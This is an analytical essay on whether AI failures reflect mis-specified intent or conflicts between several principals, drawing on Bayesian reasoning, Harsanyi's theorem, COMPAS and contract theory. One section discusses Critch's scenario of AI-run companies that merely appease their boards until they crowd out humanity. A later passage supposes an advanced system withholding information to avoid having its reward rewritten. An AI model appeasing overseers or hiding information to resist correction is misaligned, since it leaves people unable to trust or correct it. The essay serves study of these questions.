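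Lakatos accepted that an experiment may look decisive only decades later. People who have to decide what to fix in an AI system can't wait that long. They can try to agree on tests before they see the results, and they can use the evidence they already have to estimate how much an extra assumption weakens the account it rescues.

### The price of one assumption

John Dorling in 1979 and Michael Strevens in 2001 worked out how to do this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The basic quantity is the evidence ratio, which is the probability of an observation on one account divided by its probability on the other. If someone starts out thinking the two accounts equally likely and then makes an observation with a ratio of 12, they should think the first account 12 times as likely as the second.

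Suppose a firm investigates a failure of its assistant and finds that an outsider has complained. The probabilities here are invented. On the multi-principal account, the probability of such a complaint is 0.6, because systems often serve their principals at other people's expense. On the single-principal account, the probability is also 0.6 if the principal would on reflection have cared about the outsider, because failing her then often involves failing the outsider too. If she would not have cared, the probability is 0.05, because only an unrelated accident would produce the complaint.

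If we knew that she would not have cared, the evidence ratio would be 0.6 divided by 0.05, or 12 in favour of the multi-principal account. If we knew that she would have, the ratio would be 1, and the complaint would favour neither account. When the assumption that she would have cared has a probability of 0.5, the single-principal account gives the complaint a probability of

$$0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.325,$$

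and the ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.325, or about 1.85. For someone who started at even odds, the single-principal account ends up with a probability of 35%, compared with 8% if the assumption had been unavailable. The rescue worked, but it wasn't free.

The complaint also changes what a defender of the single-principal account should believe about the principal. Given that account, it raises the probability that she would have cared from 0.5 to 0.92. The complaint mostly supports this conclusion about her, although it seemed to be evidence against the account.

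Gershman uses Strevens's version of the calculation to explain why people's beliefs are so hard to dislodge:

$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{1 - P(a \mid h)}{1 - P(a \mid h)\,P(h)}\; P(h).$$

Here $h$ is the core claim, $d$ is the awkward observation, and $a$ is the auxiliary assumption that conflicts with $d$ when combined with $h$, in this case that the principal would not have cared. The formula assumes that $d$ is impossible if $h$ and $a$ are both true and certain otherwise. Suppose $a$ has a probability of 0.5 regardless of which account is right. Someone who is 90% sure of the single-principal account drops to 82%, and their confidence in $a$ falls from 50% to 9%. For someone who is 50% sure of the account, confidence in both the account and $a$ falls to 33%. The confident person mainly blames the assumption, while the undecided person blames both equally. Gershman stresses that the confident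 person need not be biased, because anyone who starts with the same probabilities and follows Bayes' rule will reach the same result.

Both should still agree about how much the complaint counts, because the evidence ratio is 2 for each. Their final probabilities differ only because their starting probabilities did. (The ratio is 2 instead of 1.85 because the formula assumes that no complaint happens by accident.) Philosophers still argue over the details, and *The Quine-Duhem Thesis*, which compares Dorling's treatment with Strevens's, prefers Dorling's.

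Two people who disagree about the auxiliary assumption are in a worse position, because they disagree about the ratio itself. In a 1979 experiment that Gershman discusses, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two fictional studies, one finding that it deters crime and the other that it doesn't. Both groups became more confident in what they already believed. Later researchers showed that this could be rational if each group suspected that the unwelcome study came from biased researchers. Two people could likewise disagree more after reading the same incident report, if one assumes that companies mean what they say about protecting outsiders and the other assumes that they don't.

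Testing the assumption separately would help. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) argues that auxiliary assumptions have their own track records, which can guide the choice of what to give up. The firm could tell fifty managers that a meeting clashes with a colleague's school pickup and count how many move it. If 45 do, a probability of about 0.9 is reasonable for a similar manager, and the evidence ratio falls to 1.10. If five do, the ratio rises to 5.7.

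On Gershman's analysis, an ad hoc assumption is one that was improbable beforehand and fits the observation very well. The term applies to both Neptune and Vulcan, though people often use it to dismiss a rescue as made up to fit the case. An account loses more support when the added assumption is less probable, so the loss grows quickly when one assumption depends on others, as Gershman says happens in conspiracy theories. Suppose the rescue requires that Ruth would have cared about the pickup, that she missed Omar's two messages about it, and that she was too busy that week to ask him. If each of these has a probability of 0.5 given the ones before it, all three hold with a probability of 0.125, and the evidence ratio rises from 1.85 with the first assumption alone to about 5.

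### Ten complaints and one assumption

A ratio of 1.85 is weak evidence, and a defender of the single-principal account could easily dismiss it. Whether they could also dismiss ten such complaints depends on how many extra assumptions they would need.

Suppose first that the complaints come from ten firms with ten different principals, and that learning about one principal reveals nothing about the others. Each rescue then needs its own assumption, with a probability of 0.5, and the defender needs nearly all ten assumptions to be true. The ratios multiply, and $1.85^{10}$ is about 460 (using the unrounded ratio).

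Now suppose that all ten complaints concern Ruth's assistant. A single assumption, that Ruth would on reflection have cared about the people her meetings affect, covers every one of them. If it is true, each complaint has a probability of 0.6, and if it is false, each has a probability of 0.05. The evidence ratio for all ten together is

$$\frac{0.6^{10}}{0.5 \times 0.6^{10} + 0.5 \times 0.05^{10}} \approx 2.$$

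The first complaint brings the ratio to 1.85 and the second to 1.99. The other eight barely change it, because by then anyone who still holds the single-principal account is nearly certain that Ruth would have cared.

The table gives the evidence ratio in favour of the multi-principal account for three probabilities of the rescuing assumption.

| Probability of each assumption | One complaint | Ten complaints, ten separate assumptions | Ten complaints, one shared assumption |
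|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.85 | 460 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 37 million | 10 |

So the number of cases that don't fit an account matters much less than the number of independent assumptions needed to explain them. People seem to judge in a similar way. Gershman cites a 1983 study by Weber and Crocker, which found that people revised a stereotype more when departures from it were spread across many individuals than when the same departures were concentrated in a few. One assumption is enough to treat a few odd individuals as exceptions.

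This makes sweeping assumptions attractive. Someone might explain the complaints from ten different firms by assuming that everyone who uses an AI assistant would, on reflection, care about everyone it affects. That is much harder to believe than the same assumption about Ruth. But with these numbers it still weakens the account less than ten separate even-chance assumptions would, provided its probability is above about 1 in 460.

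The drawback of a shared assumption is that a single discovery can undermine it in every case. If Ruth hears about all ten clashes and sincerely says, after thinking it over, that she doesn't mind, the ratio jumps from 2 to $12^{10}$, or about 62 billion. With ten separate assumptions, the same discovery about one principal would raise the total only from 460 to about 3,000. Both those who rely on a shared assumption and their opponents therefore have a strong reason to find out whether it is true.

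These totals compare the view that all ten failures were misreadings with the view that all ten were conflicts, and few people hold either. For the ten firms, a view that gives each failure an even chance of being a misreading or a conflict would trail the all-conflict view by a factor of about 13, while the all-misreading view trails it by a factor of 460.

The example also favors the multi-principal account more than real cases usually do, because it requires no extra assumptions from that account. In the three incidents, each account needed an assumption of its own. If the opposing assumptions in a case are equally probable, and the evidence is equally likely under either account combined with its assumption, the ratio is 1.

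### Fitting a case and making it likely

A case fits both accounts if each has some plausible set of assumptions under which the case could have happened. The case is neutral only if it is equally likely on both accounts, which means an evidence ratio of 1, so showing that a case can be recast doesn't by itself show that it is neutral. The outsider's complaint, for example, fits both accounts but favours the multi-principal account by 1.85 to 1. Ten complaints that each fit both accounts can together favour one of them by 460 to 1.

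Fitting a case is weak support for an account that would have fitted any outcome. Roberts and Pashler (2000), in *How persuasive is a good fit*, made this criticism of psychological theories with free parameters, which are quantities the theorist can set after seeing the data. A good fit doesn't show which results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those results out, or whether any of them was plausible. Roberts and Pashler say that readers need to know all three, and they could find no theory supported mainly by good fits that had led to progress.

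Critics replied with six supposed counterexamples, including Kepler's work. *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)* accepts that Kepler's work was good science but attributes its success to the fact that his theory clearly ruled some things out, so the data could plausibly have contradicted it. *Arrested Theory Development* similarly argues that good theories must be hard to vary, and attributes psychology's trouble in replicating its results to an abundance of flexible ones.

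A calculation with probabilities supports the same conclusion. There are four possible outcomes after the Thursday meeting: nobody complains, only Ruth does, only Omar does, or both do. Suppose one account assigns in advance a probability of 0.6 to a complaint from Omar alone. A second account can be adjusted to fit any of the four outcomes and gives no reason to expect one over another, so it assigns each a probability of 0.25. If only Omar complains, both accounts fit, but the evidence favours the first by 2.4 to 1. That advantage came with a risk, because the first account had only 0.4 left to divide among the other three outcomes. If it divided that equally, a complaint from Ruth alone would have favoured the second account by almost 2 to 1.

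The weights in the multi-principal account are also free parameters. With the earlier values for Ruth and Omar (10 and 2 for Thursday, 4 and 9 for Wednesday), Thursday is the better choice if Ruth's weight is more than 7/6 of Omar's, and Wednesday is better if it is less. Someone who can choose the weights after seeing the booking can explain either one, so explaining the actual booking does not count in the account's favor. But if the assistant had booked Friday evening, worth 1 to each of them, no positive weights could explain that choice.

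## Recasting a conflict as mis-specified intent

When two people clearly seem to want different things, defenders of the single-principal account need an extra assumption to save the account. They usually construct this assumption in the same few steps, and how much it weakens their account depends on how likely each step is to hold.

For example, a letting agency might use an AI assistant to arrange repairs and tell it to keep costs low. In January a tenant called Joan reports that her boiler has failed. The assistant books the cheapest plumber, who can't come for nine days, and Joan complains. This looks like a conflict between the agency, which wanted a cheap repair, and Joan, who wanted a quick one.

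To recast the conflict, a defender of the single-principal account names the agency as the only principal and treats it as one person. They then replace what the agency said with its considered intent, which they assume includes some concern for tenants, a wish to obey the law, and an interest in keeping good tenants for years. On this reading, Joan's complaint is evidence of a gap between what the agency meant and what it told the assistant. The agency never meant to leave anyone without heating for nine days, and a fuller instruction would have brought a plumber the next morning.

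That may well be true, but each step assumes something about the agency that somebody could check.

| Step | What it assumes | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Name the agency as the one principal | Its managers agree, or have a settled way of deciding, and the assistant does not also work for Joan | The managers still disagree after talking it over, or the agency promised tenants that the assistant would act for them |
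| Replace the instruction with considered intent | The agency would change the instruction if it knew the consequences | The agency hears about the nine-day wait and leaves the instruction alone |
| Include care for others | It would pay extra to spare a tenant even if nobody made it | It pays extra only when a tenant threatens bad publicity |
| Include the law | The law requires a quick repair, and the agency means to obey it | The law allows nine days, or the agency budgets for the fines |
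| Include the long run | Treating tenants badly costs the agency more in the end | Housing is so scarce that a new tenant will pay the same rent |
| Call the complaint a gap | Joan would have accepted what the agency wanted on reflection | On reflection the agency would have sent someone in five days, and Joan would still have objected |

Any one of the assumptions about care, the law and the long run is enough if it is strong enough. If each has an even chance of being true, independently of the others, the probability that at least one is true is 0.875. This makes the move easier to justify than the length of the table suggests. A defender can also fall back on the law if the agency turns out not to care, and on the long run if the law turns out to allow nine days. Opponents should therefore ask which assumption the defender is relying on before anyone questions the agency.

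The last assumption is easy to overlook, because an agency can care about its tenants and still prefer the cheap plumber. Suppose the nine-day repair is worth 10 to the agency and 1 to Joan, and the next-day repair is worth 6 to the agency and 9 to Joan. If the agency counts Joan's welfare at 30% of its own, it still prefers the slow repair, 10.3 to 8.7. It prefers the quick repair only if it counts her welfare at more than half of its own. So the defender has to assume that the agency cares enough about Joan to prefer the quick repair, and a few kind words about its tenants would not establish that.

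### Companies run by AI

Naming a company as the principal is harder when its choices depend on what its competitors do. In March 2021 Critch published an extreme example in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*.

In his story, software that can do a manager's job spreads through nearly every industry, because companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies close deals fastest, and they form a network that can build almost anything without outside help. They sell people many cheap goods, which makes it hard to show in court that they are doing harm. Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Eventually the companies use up resources that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water, and humanity dies out.

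Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers do, and again with banks that keep up by automating themselves. Because the ending is the same each time, he traces it to competitive pressure as well as to the individual systems. He regards the two explanations as compatible, just as chemistry and biology both describe the human body, but they suggest different remedies. One is to make sure each system strongly prefers not to push humans aside, and the other is to reduce the pressure and give companies better ways to cooperate.

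Christiano, who defines alignment only as trying to do what the operator wants, replied in the comments that these systems were misaligned with their own shareholders. He asked why a company would pursue production for its own sake if the AI running it worked for its owners. An AI chief executive that served its board would tell the board where things were heading. If food and oxygen were running out, it would put as much effort into securing them as into building factories. He considered the systems misaligned because they could do something much better for their principals, knew this, and didn't care. To him, an AI that keeps its board content day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants was a central example of misalignment.

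Critch answered that the boards would have given up the chance to object. Meetings between the AI and its board slow a company down, so the board tells the AI to act without meeting first. The AI warns that it will then follow the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree, and in his version each board knowingly accepts a little less of it.

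They also disagreed about how much a company would lose by looking after people. Christiano thought it would lose very little. By his estimate, someone who saves 95% of their income in an economy that saves 99% would still have about half of their original share of the world's wealth after the economy grew 10,000-fold. Critch accepted that the long-run loss is tiny, but thought ruthless companies could still win early on because the people who built them would fail to agree on restraint.

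Two AIs can both meet Christiano's criterion and still leave both of their principals worse off than they could have been. Suppose two companies can each operate carefully or fast, and each has an AI that serves its board perfectly. Each board gets 3 if both companies are careful and 1 if both are fast. If only one is fast, its board gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each AI will choose fast whatever the other company does, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Both boards therefore get 1, though they would have got 3 if both companies had been careful. Neither AI could have done better for its board by changing only its own choice, so neither is misaligned by Christiano's criterion.

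The verdict changes if the two AIs could have arranged a binding deal to be careful, a joint improvement that would have got each board 3. Another participant asked why well-aligned AI executives wouldn't go from company to company proposing such deals. Critch argued that serving a board well doesn't make a system successful at bargaining with other companies, and he cited antitrust law as an obstacle. Christiano agreed that aligned systems don't automatically succeed at bargaining, but the two still disagreed about how often a deal would be possible. They were discussing an imagined future, so neither could check, whereas investigators of a real company could at least read what its AI had told the board.

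The criterion also requires that the systems know about the better option. One commenter imagined military AIs that are bad at bargaining, make hair-trigger threats, and sincerely advise their governments that these threats are safe. Those systems don't meet the criterion, but the war they start could still count as a single-principal failure, because that account covers honest misjudgements as well as bad motives.

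Shareholders may also want more than one thing. A commenter also pointed out that a company can raise its share price by poisoning the society its shareholders live in, or by destroying a competitor whose shares they also own. A defender who names "the shareholders" as the principal has to say whether that means their interests as investors in this company or their interests overall.

Christiano later wrote a similar story and presented it as a failure of alignment. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah commented that the story needed both a failure of alignment and a failure of coordination, and would stop being very plausible if people fixed either one. Critch agreed. If they are right, fixing either failure would have prevented the disaster, so asking which single change would have prevented it can't settle which account is correct in a case like this.

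### Writing a compromise as one person's wishes

The agency's concern for Joan could be expressed as a number, the rate at which it counted her welfare against its own. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem showing that many groups can be described with such numbers.

The theorem has three conditions. First, each person ranks gambles consistently, as if they gave every outcome a number and chose the gamble with the highest average. Second, the group's ranking is consistent in the same sense. Third, the group treats two options as equal if they are equally good for everyone, and prefers an option that is better for someone and worse for nobody. If all three hold, the group acts as if it gave each person a fixed weight and maximised the weighted sum of their numbers.

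*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains the proof with two people sharing out fruit. (The numbers here are invented.) Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so for each of them a coconut is worth 0 and a banana 1. An apple is worth 0.6 to Ann, meaning she would be just as happy with a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut. A strawberry is worth 0.8 to Bob. For the group, 0 means both get coconuts and 1 means both get bananas. The problem is to work out what giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry is worth to the group.

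Compare two coin tosses:

- In the first, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts.
- In the second, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob the strawberry.

Ann has an even chance of the apple in both tosses, and Bob has an even chance of the strawberry in both, so the group must value the tosses equally. The group values a toss at the average of its two outcomes, and two coconuts are worth 0. So the outcome where Ann gets the apple and Bob gets the strawberry is worth as much as the outcome where Ann gets the apple and Bob gets a coconut plus the outcome where Ann gets a coconut and Bob gets the strawberry.

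The group now has to decide how good it is for Ann to have a banana while Bob has a coconut. Let that be 0.4. An apple for Ann with a coconut for Bob is then worth 60% of 0.4, or 0.24. The opposite case, a banana for Bob and a coconut for Ann, must be worth 0.6, because the two cases have to add up to 1. A strawberry for Bob with a coconut for Ann is therefore worth 80% of 0.6, or 0.48. The total is

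$$0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.72,$$

where 0.4 is Ann's weight and 0.6 is Bob's.

This helps the single-principal account because a sum with fixed weights can always be read as one person's wishes. When Ruth's wishes counted double, the office assistant preferred Thursday to Wednesday by 22 to 17. If Ruth is instead the only principal, and her considered intent counts Omar's welfare at half her own, Thursday is worth 10 plus half of 2, or 11, and Wednesday is worth 4 plus half of 9, or 8.5. These are half the earlier totals. An assistant that weights Ruth and Omar two to one will therefore always make the same bookings as one that serves only Ruth with this intent, so nobody could tell them apart from the calendar.

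*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* extends the argument to an AI that serves everybody. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal to have an AI do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. The post argues that such an AI has to put everyone's preferences on a common scale and add them up, because otherwise it could make a choice that is bad for everyone.

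Some groups don't meet Harsanyi's conditions. A mother with one sweet and two children might not mind which child gets it, but still prefer tossing a coin to handing it to one of them. No weighted sum can produce that preference, because a coin toss between two equally valued outcomes has the same expected value as either outcome. The economist Peter Diamond raised roughly this objection in 1967. The theorem also takes the probabilities as given, so it doesn't cover people who disagree about what is likely to happen. A single fixed sum also would not fit a couple whose weights change as one of them gains power.

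### Who chose the weights

Ann's weight came from deciding how good it is for her to have the best fruit while Bob has the worst, and Ann and Bob would probably disagree about that. Someone had to choose 0.4 over, say, 0.7, and a supporter of the multi-principal account can object that this choice was the conflict. Harsanyi's proof assumes this choice has already been made, so it can't show that there was nothing to disagree about.

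Counting everyone equally doesn't avoid the choice. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* notes that the original theorem allows some people's votes to count for more than others', and that equality requires a further assumption. Even then, equal weights mean little until someone decides how Ann's step from coconut to banana compares with Bob's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the economist Kenneth Arrow held that such comparisons between people have no meaning. In Nebel's summary, the philosopher John Broome takes the milder view that when we judge whether a benefit to one person counts for more than a benefit to another, we are also setting their scales. On either view, Ann and Bob's preferences alone don't determine the weights.

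The economist Amartya Sen raised a different objection, that Harsanyi's weights depend on the preferences they combine and so might change whenever somebody's preferences did. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, answered this by proving a version in which the same weights hold whatever people want. This version also requires that the group's ranking of two options depend only on how much each person values those two. The result doesn't determine what the weights should be, but it somewhat helps defend the single-principal account, since an intent that shifted with every new preference would hardly count as one intent.

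The recasting is most convincing when someone with the authority to set the weights did so before the system acted. If the law entitles tenants like Joan to a working boiler within a day, legislators have already weighed tenants' comfort against agencies' costs, and an assistant that books a plumber for the following week has failed to carry out that decision. If nobody had set the weights, anyone who defends the recasting by saying that the agency "really" counted Joan at 60% is choosing that figure for the agency after the complaint.

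### The COMPAS risk scores

COMPAS, a program developed by Northpointe, rates criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica used records from Broward County, Florida, to report that the program was biased against Black defendants. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2016) gives the error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

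Northpointe replied that COMPAS was fair in another sense. About the same share of people rated high risk went on to reoffend in both groups, so a judge could read the rating the same way for everyone.

It is tempting to treat this as a badly specified goal. Somebody told the program to be accurate and forgot to tell it to be fair, and a better instruction would have covered both. Chouldechova's 2017 version of the paper shows why that doesn't work, using a formula that holds for any way of sorting people into high and low risk:

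$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR}).$$

- $p$ is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of high-risk people who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the program rates as low risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom it rates as high risk.

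In a hypothetical example, a program rates two groups of 1,000 people for their risk of reoffending, with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in both. In the first group the base rate is 50%, so 500 people reoffend and the program catches 300 of them. Those 300 have to make up 60% of its high-risk ratings, so it must also give that rating to 200 of the 500 people who don't reoffend, a false positive rate of 40%. In the second group the base rate is 20%. The program catches 120 of the 200 reoffenders and wrongly flags 80 of the other 800 people, a false positive rate of 10%. A high-risk rating is equally likely to be correct in both groups and the program misses the same share of reoffenders, yet a person who will not reoffend is four times as likely to get a high-risk rating in the first group.

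In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Chouldechova calculates that the program would have had to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended in order to give both groups the same false positive rate while keeping the meaning of a high-risk rating equal. The other option is to let the rating's meaning differ, for example by using a different cut-off for each group. Chouldechova thinks this may be better in some cases, but a white defendant whose score would have been low risk under the other group's cut-off could reasonably object.

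Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. Their three conditions are that a given score means the same probability of reoffending in both groups, that reoffenders have the same average score in both, and that non-reoffenders have the same average score in both. All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, whether a program or a person assigns the scores. They can hold approximately only if one of those two cases approximately holds. Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend which condition to give up. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) warns that changing an algorithm to improve matters can lead to "difficult stakeholder choices".

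So no clearer instruction would have given both groups every kind of equality, and the last step of the recasting fails. Better data might narrow the gap between the groups' base rates. The records include only offenders who were caught, and Chouldechova points out that American police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the latest FBI figures. If the police catch Black offenders more often than white ones, the true base rates could be closer than the recorded 51% and 39%. If the true rates were equal, all the equalities could hold at once.

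A defender of the single-principal account can also reply that the formula is about arithmetic and would hold even if only one person cared about the scores. A judge who wanted every kind of equality would still have to give one up. On this view the court was the one principal, and it should have chosen among them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a way to choose, by asking what the decision is for. In its account, equal false negative rates may matter most for a test that only leads to a second look, and equal false positive rates for detention, where a false positive means jailing someone who would not have offended.

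The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on COMPAS in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The judge who sentenced Loomis had mentioned his high score, and Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. The court allowed judges to consider the scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Men reoffend more often on average, and the court also held that accounting for gender makes the scores more accurate, which benefits defendants as well as the justice system.

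The court made no such choice about race. It required a written warning to judges that some studies had raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk, and said it was in no position to evaluate the research. It had to address gender because Loomis had challenged its use. The court also ruled two months before Kleinberg and colleagues published their proof, when it was easier to hope that further research would remove the problem.

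If the court was the only principal, it had not worked out its own goal on race, which is the first of the places where Korinek and Balwit say delegation can go wrong. That is a fair criticism of the court, but deciding on a goal would have met only some of the objections. A defendant who mainly wanted someone accountable to choose openly might have accepted either rule. But if the court had knowingly chosen to let one group keep having more false positives, a defendant in that group who would not have reoffended would still have had a reason to object.

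## Recasting a misunderstanding as a hidden conflict

People who favour the multi-principal account can do the opposite and recast an apparent misunderstanding as a conflict. In Korinek and Balwit's example of the late-night call to the wrong Jon, the phone could have asked the man which Jon he meant. Perhaps its maker left that question out because phones that ask questions seem slow in the shop. In that case, the man wanted a careful phone, but the maker designed it to seem quick.

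If the maker had no such interest, a defender of the multi-principal account can look for a conflict between what the caller wanted at different times. He wanted no questions on his way to the party, but the next morning he wished the phone had asked one.

Each step of this recasting assumes something that somebody could check.

| Step | What it assumes | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Find who would have paid for the missing question | The question had a cost, and the cost fell on the maker | Development estimates, or sales figures for phones that do ask |
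| Treat the maker's interest as the reason for the gap | The maker noticed the gap before the call and left it open to save that cost | A proposal to add the question, dated before the call, and somebody's reason for rejecting it |
| Set the maker's interest against the caller's | The caller would have put up with a slower phone | Callers who can switch the question on do so, and leave it on |
| Call the result a conflict | The maker would have refused even if it had known what callers wanted | The maker hears the complaints and still leaves the question out |
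| If there is nobody else, split the caller in two | His evening and morning wishes stay opposed after he has thought about both | He switches the question off every evening and regrets it every morning |

It is easy to find somebody who saved money, but that is weak evidence of a hidden conflict. A phone maker saves money on every feature it leaves out, including thousands that nobody has ever missed. An email connecting the company's interest to the decision would be much better evidence, such as one in which a manager refuses to have the phone ask which Jon a customer means because the question would slow calls down. If there is no such email, the company may have kept its reasons out of writing, or nobody there may have thought about customers who know two Jons, in which case its interest didn't shape the design.

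Even the email would not be enough to show a conflict if callers agreed with the manager. Suppose the question adds two seconds to each of a thousand calls a year, which is about 33 minutes in total. A caller who would rather risk waking his boss once than spend those 33 minutes would also have left the question out, so he and the maker wanted the phone to work the same way, even though he was unlucky.

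### Why people leave instructions incomplete

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the best general argument that gaps in an AI system's goals have reasons. They compare the goal to a contract. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every situation, and economists have long accepted that people can rarely write one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the same is true of reward functions, the formulas that score an AI system's behaviour, and conclude that a badly specified reward "is not an accident".

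They mean that gaps are predictable and mostly unavoidable, even when everyone shares a goal, not that somebody wanted them. Many of the reasons they collect concern the difficulty of foresight. People can't think of every situation, or they decide that thinking of more would take too much effort. People also leave out contract terms that a court couldn't check, just as designers leave out goals that no known training method can teach. Sometimes people expect to know more later, so they plan to renegotiate or to let a judge fill the gap.

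"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" describes a designer who rewards a robot for carrying boxes across an empty room. Later somebody puts a vase in the robot's path, and the robot knocks it over. A person hired to carry the boxes would walk round the vase even though her contract doesn't mention it, because law and custom add unwritten terms. The designer left the vase out of the reward because the room had no vase in it at the time, and nobody gained from the omission.

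The remaining reasons are strategic, and only these support recasting a misunderstanding as a hidden conflict. For example, a house seller who knows that the cellar floods has a reason not to suggest a clause about flooding, because raising the subject would reveal what he knows and lower the price.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say that the strategic reasons carry over to AI less obviously than the others, because designers don't bargain with a machine over its reward. They offer two possible parallels, and neither involves a second principal. A designer may hide information from a learning system so that it works better in new settings, which serves the designer's own goal. A more advanced system might withhold information to stop people from rewriting its reward, but that would be a conflict between people and the machine. Vendors and customers do bargain, though, so a vendor could keep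 quiet about a known danger, like the house seller.

A deliberate gap in a contract is not proof of a conflict either. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a well-known argument for paying teachers a fixed salary even though test scores are easy to measure. Paying for scores would encourage teachers to drill pupils for the test and neglect creative problem-solving. A school that leaves scores out of the contract does so to serve its own goals.

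When one party would pay for an improvement and another would benefit, their interests can conflict, but often they can make a deal. Suppose the question about Jon costs the maker £1 per phone and is worth £3 to the buyer. The maker could add it and charge £2 more, which would leave both better off, so leaving it out was a missed joint improvement. If the question is worth only 50p to the buyer, neither should want it. A conflict arises only if something blocks the deal. For example, buyers may be unable to tell in the shop whether a phone will ask the question, so the maker can't charge for it. The maker then saves £1 per phone by leaving the question out, while each buyer misses out on something worth £3.

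### Splitting one person in two

Some serious theories treat one person as several parties. *"Eyes Open" Self Control* describes self-control as a kind of bargaining in which people make contracts with themselves over time. It also acknowledges that, on this theory, knowing someone's incentives doesn't let us predict a unique set of preferences. That may be true of people, but it makes an explanation based on several selves easy to fit to almost anything they do.

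The caller may not be in conflict with himself, though. If he thinks about both the evening and the morning and decides that the phone should ask only after ten at night, he has a single considered intent, which the phone missed. Treating him as two parties explains the failure only if he never settles on what he wants. The same applies to treating the ChatGPT user who enjoyed the flattery and that user six months later as two parties.

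Splitting a person into roles has the same problem. A shop owner who also works at the till may want quick sales as a cashier and careful records as an owner. She still has to decide how much speed to give up for accuracy, and once she has, an assistant can follow her decision.

### How many people it takes to explain anything

Suppose an assistant orders lunch for an office from Angelo's, the Bento Bar or the Curry House, depending on which are open. When only two are open, it picks Angelo's over the Bento Bar, the Bento Bar over the Curry House, and the Curry House over Angelo's. When all three are open, it picks Angelo's. No single ranking of the restaurants can produce these choices, because it would have to put Angelo's both above and below the Curry House.

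Two rankings can. Ines likes Angelo's best, then the Bento Bar, then the Curry House, and Karl's ranking is the exact reverse.

| Open | Order | Whose ranking explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Angelo's, Bento Bar | Angelo's | Ines |
| Bento Bar, Curry House | Bento Bar | Ines |
| Angelo's, Curry House | Curry House | Karl |
| All three | Angelo's | Ines |

Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) proved in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* that any pattern of choices among $n$ options can be explained using at most $n-1$ rankings, where each choice is the best available option on at least one of them. This means a misunderstanding can always be recast as a conflict between rankings.

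The proof starts with a restaurant that the assistant does not choose when everything is open, such as the Bento Bar. Every other restaurant is given a fan who ranks it first and the Bento Bar second. When the assistant orders from Angelo's or the Curry House, the order can be explained as serving that restaurant's fan. When it orders from the Bento Bar, at least one other restaurant must be closed, and the order can be explained as serving the closed restaurant's fan, who likes the Bento Bar best of those still open.

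With ten restaurants, there are 1,013 combinations in which at least two are open. Nine imaginary colleagues are enough to explain whatever the assistant orders in each combination, even if it picks at random.

A single ranking is far more restrictive. With three restaurants, it can produce only 6 of the 24 possible patterns of orders. With four, it can produce only 24 of 20,736. Two people are enough to account for any pattern with three restaurants, and three people are enough with four, so an explanation that allows that many people doesn't rule out any pattern.

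An explanation that needs only a few people can still be informative. Kalai and colleagues proved that, as the number of options $n$ grows, the share of choice patterns that fewer than $n-1$ rankings can explain shrinks towards zero. If two people's rankings explained every order from ten restaurants, that would be informative, because hardly any pattern can be explained with so few.

Even if no single ranking explains the lunch orders, that wouldn't show that there were two people, because one person could apply different rankings in different situations. Kalai and colleagues describe their own result this way. They give the example of a diner who picks chicken when the menu offers only chicken and steak, but picks steak when it also offers frog's legs. Explaining both choices takes two rankings of the dishes. Sen's explanation is that the diner wants a good dinner throughout and infers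 something about the quality of the other dishes from seeing frog's legs on the menu. Similarly, the lunch orders might all follow the wishes of one office manager who, for some reason, prefers curry on days when the Bento Bar is closed. The same orders therefore fit two people with fixed tastes or one person whose wishes vary with the context.

Counting rankings can also miss a simple explanation. Some people always order the second-cheapest wine on the list. To explain such a person's choices from every possible selection of 16 wines, we would need four rankings, and each doubling of the list would require another. But the person's belief that the cheapest wine is undrinkable explains all of these choices. Kalai and colleagues stress that their method does not use such facts and suits cases where none are available.

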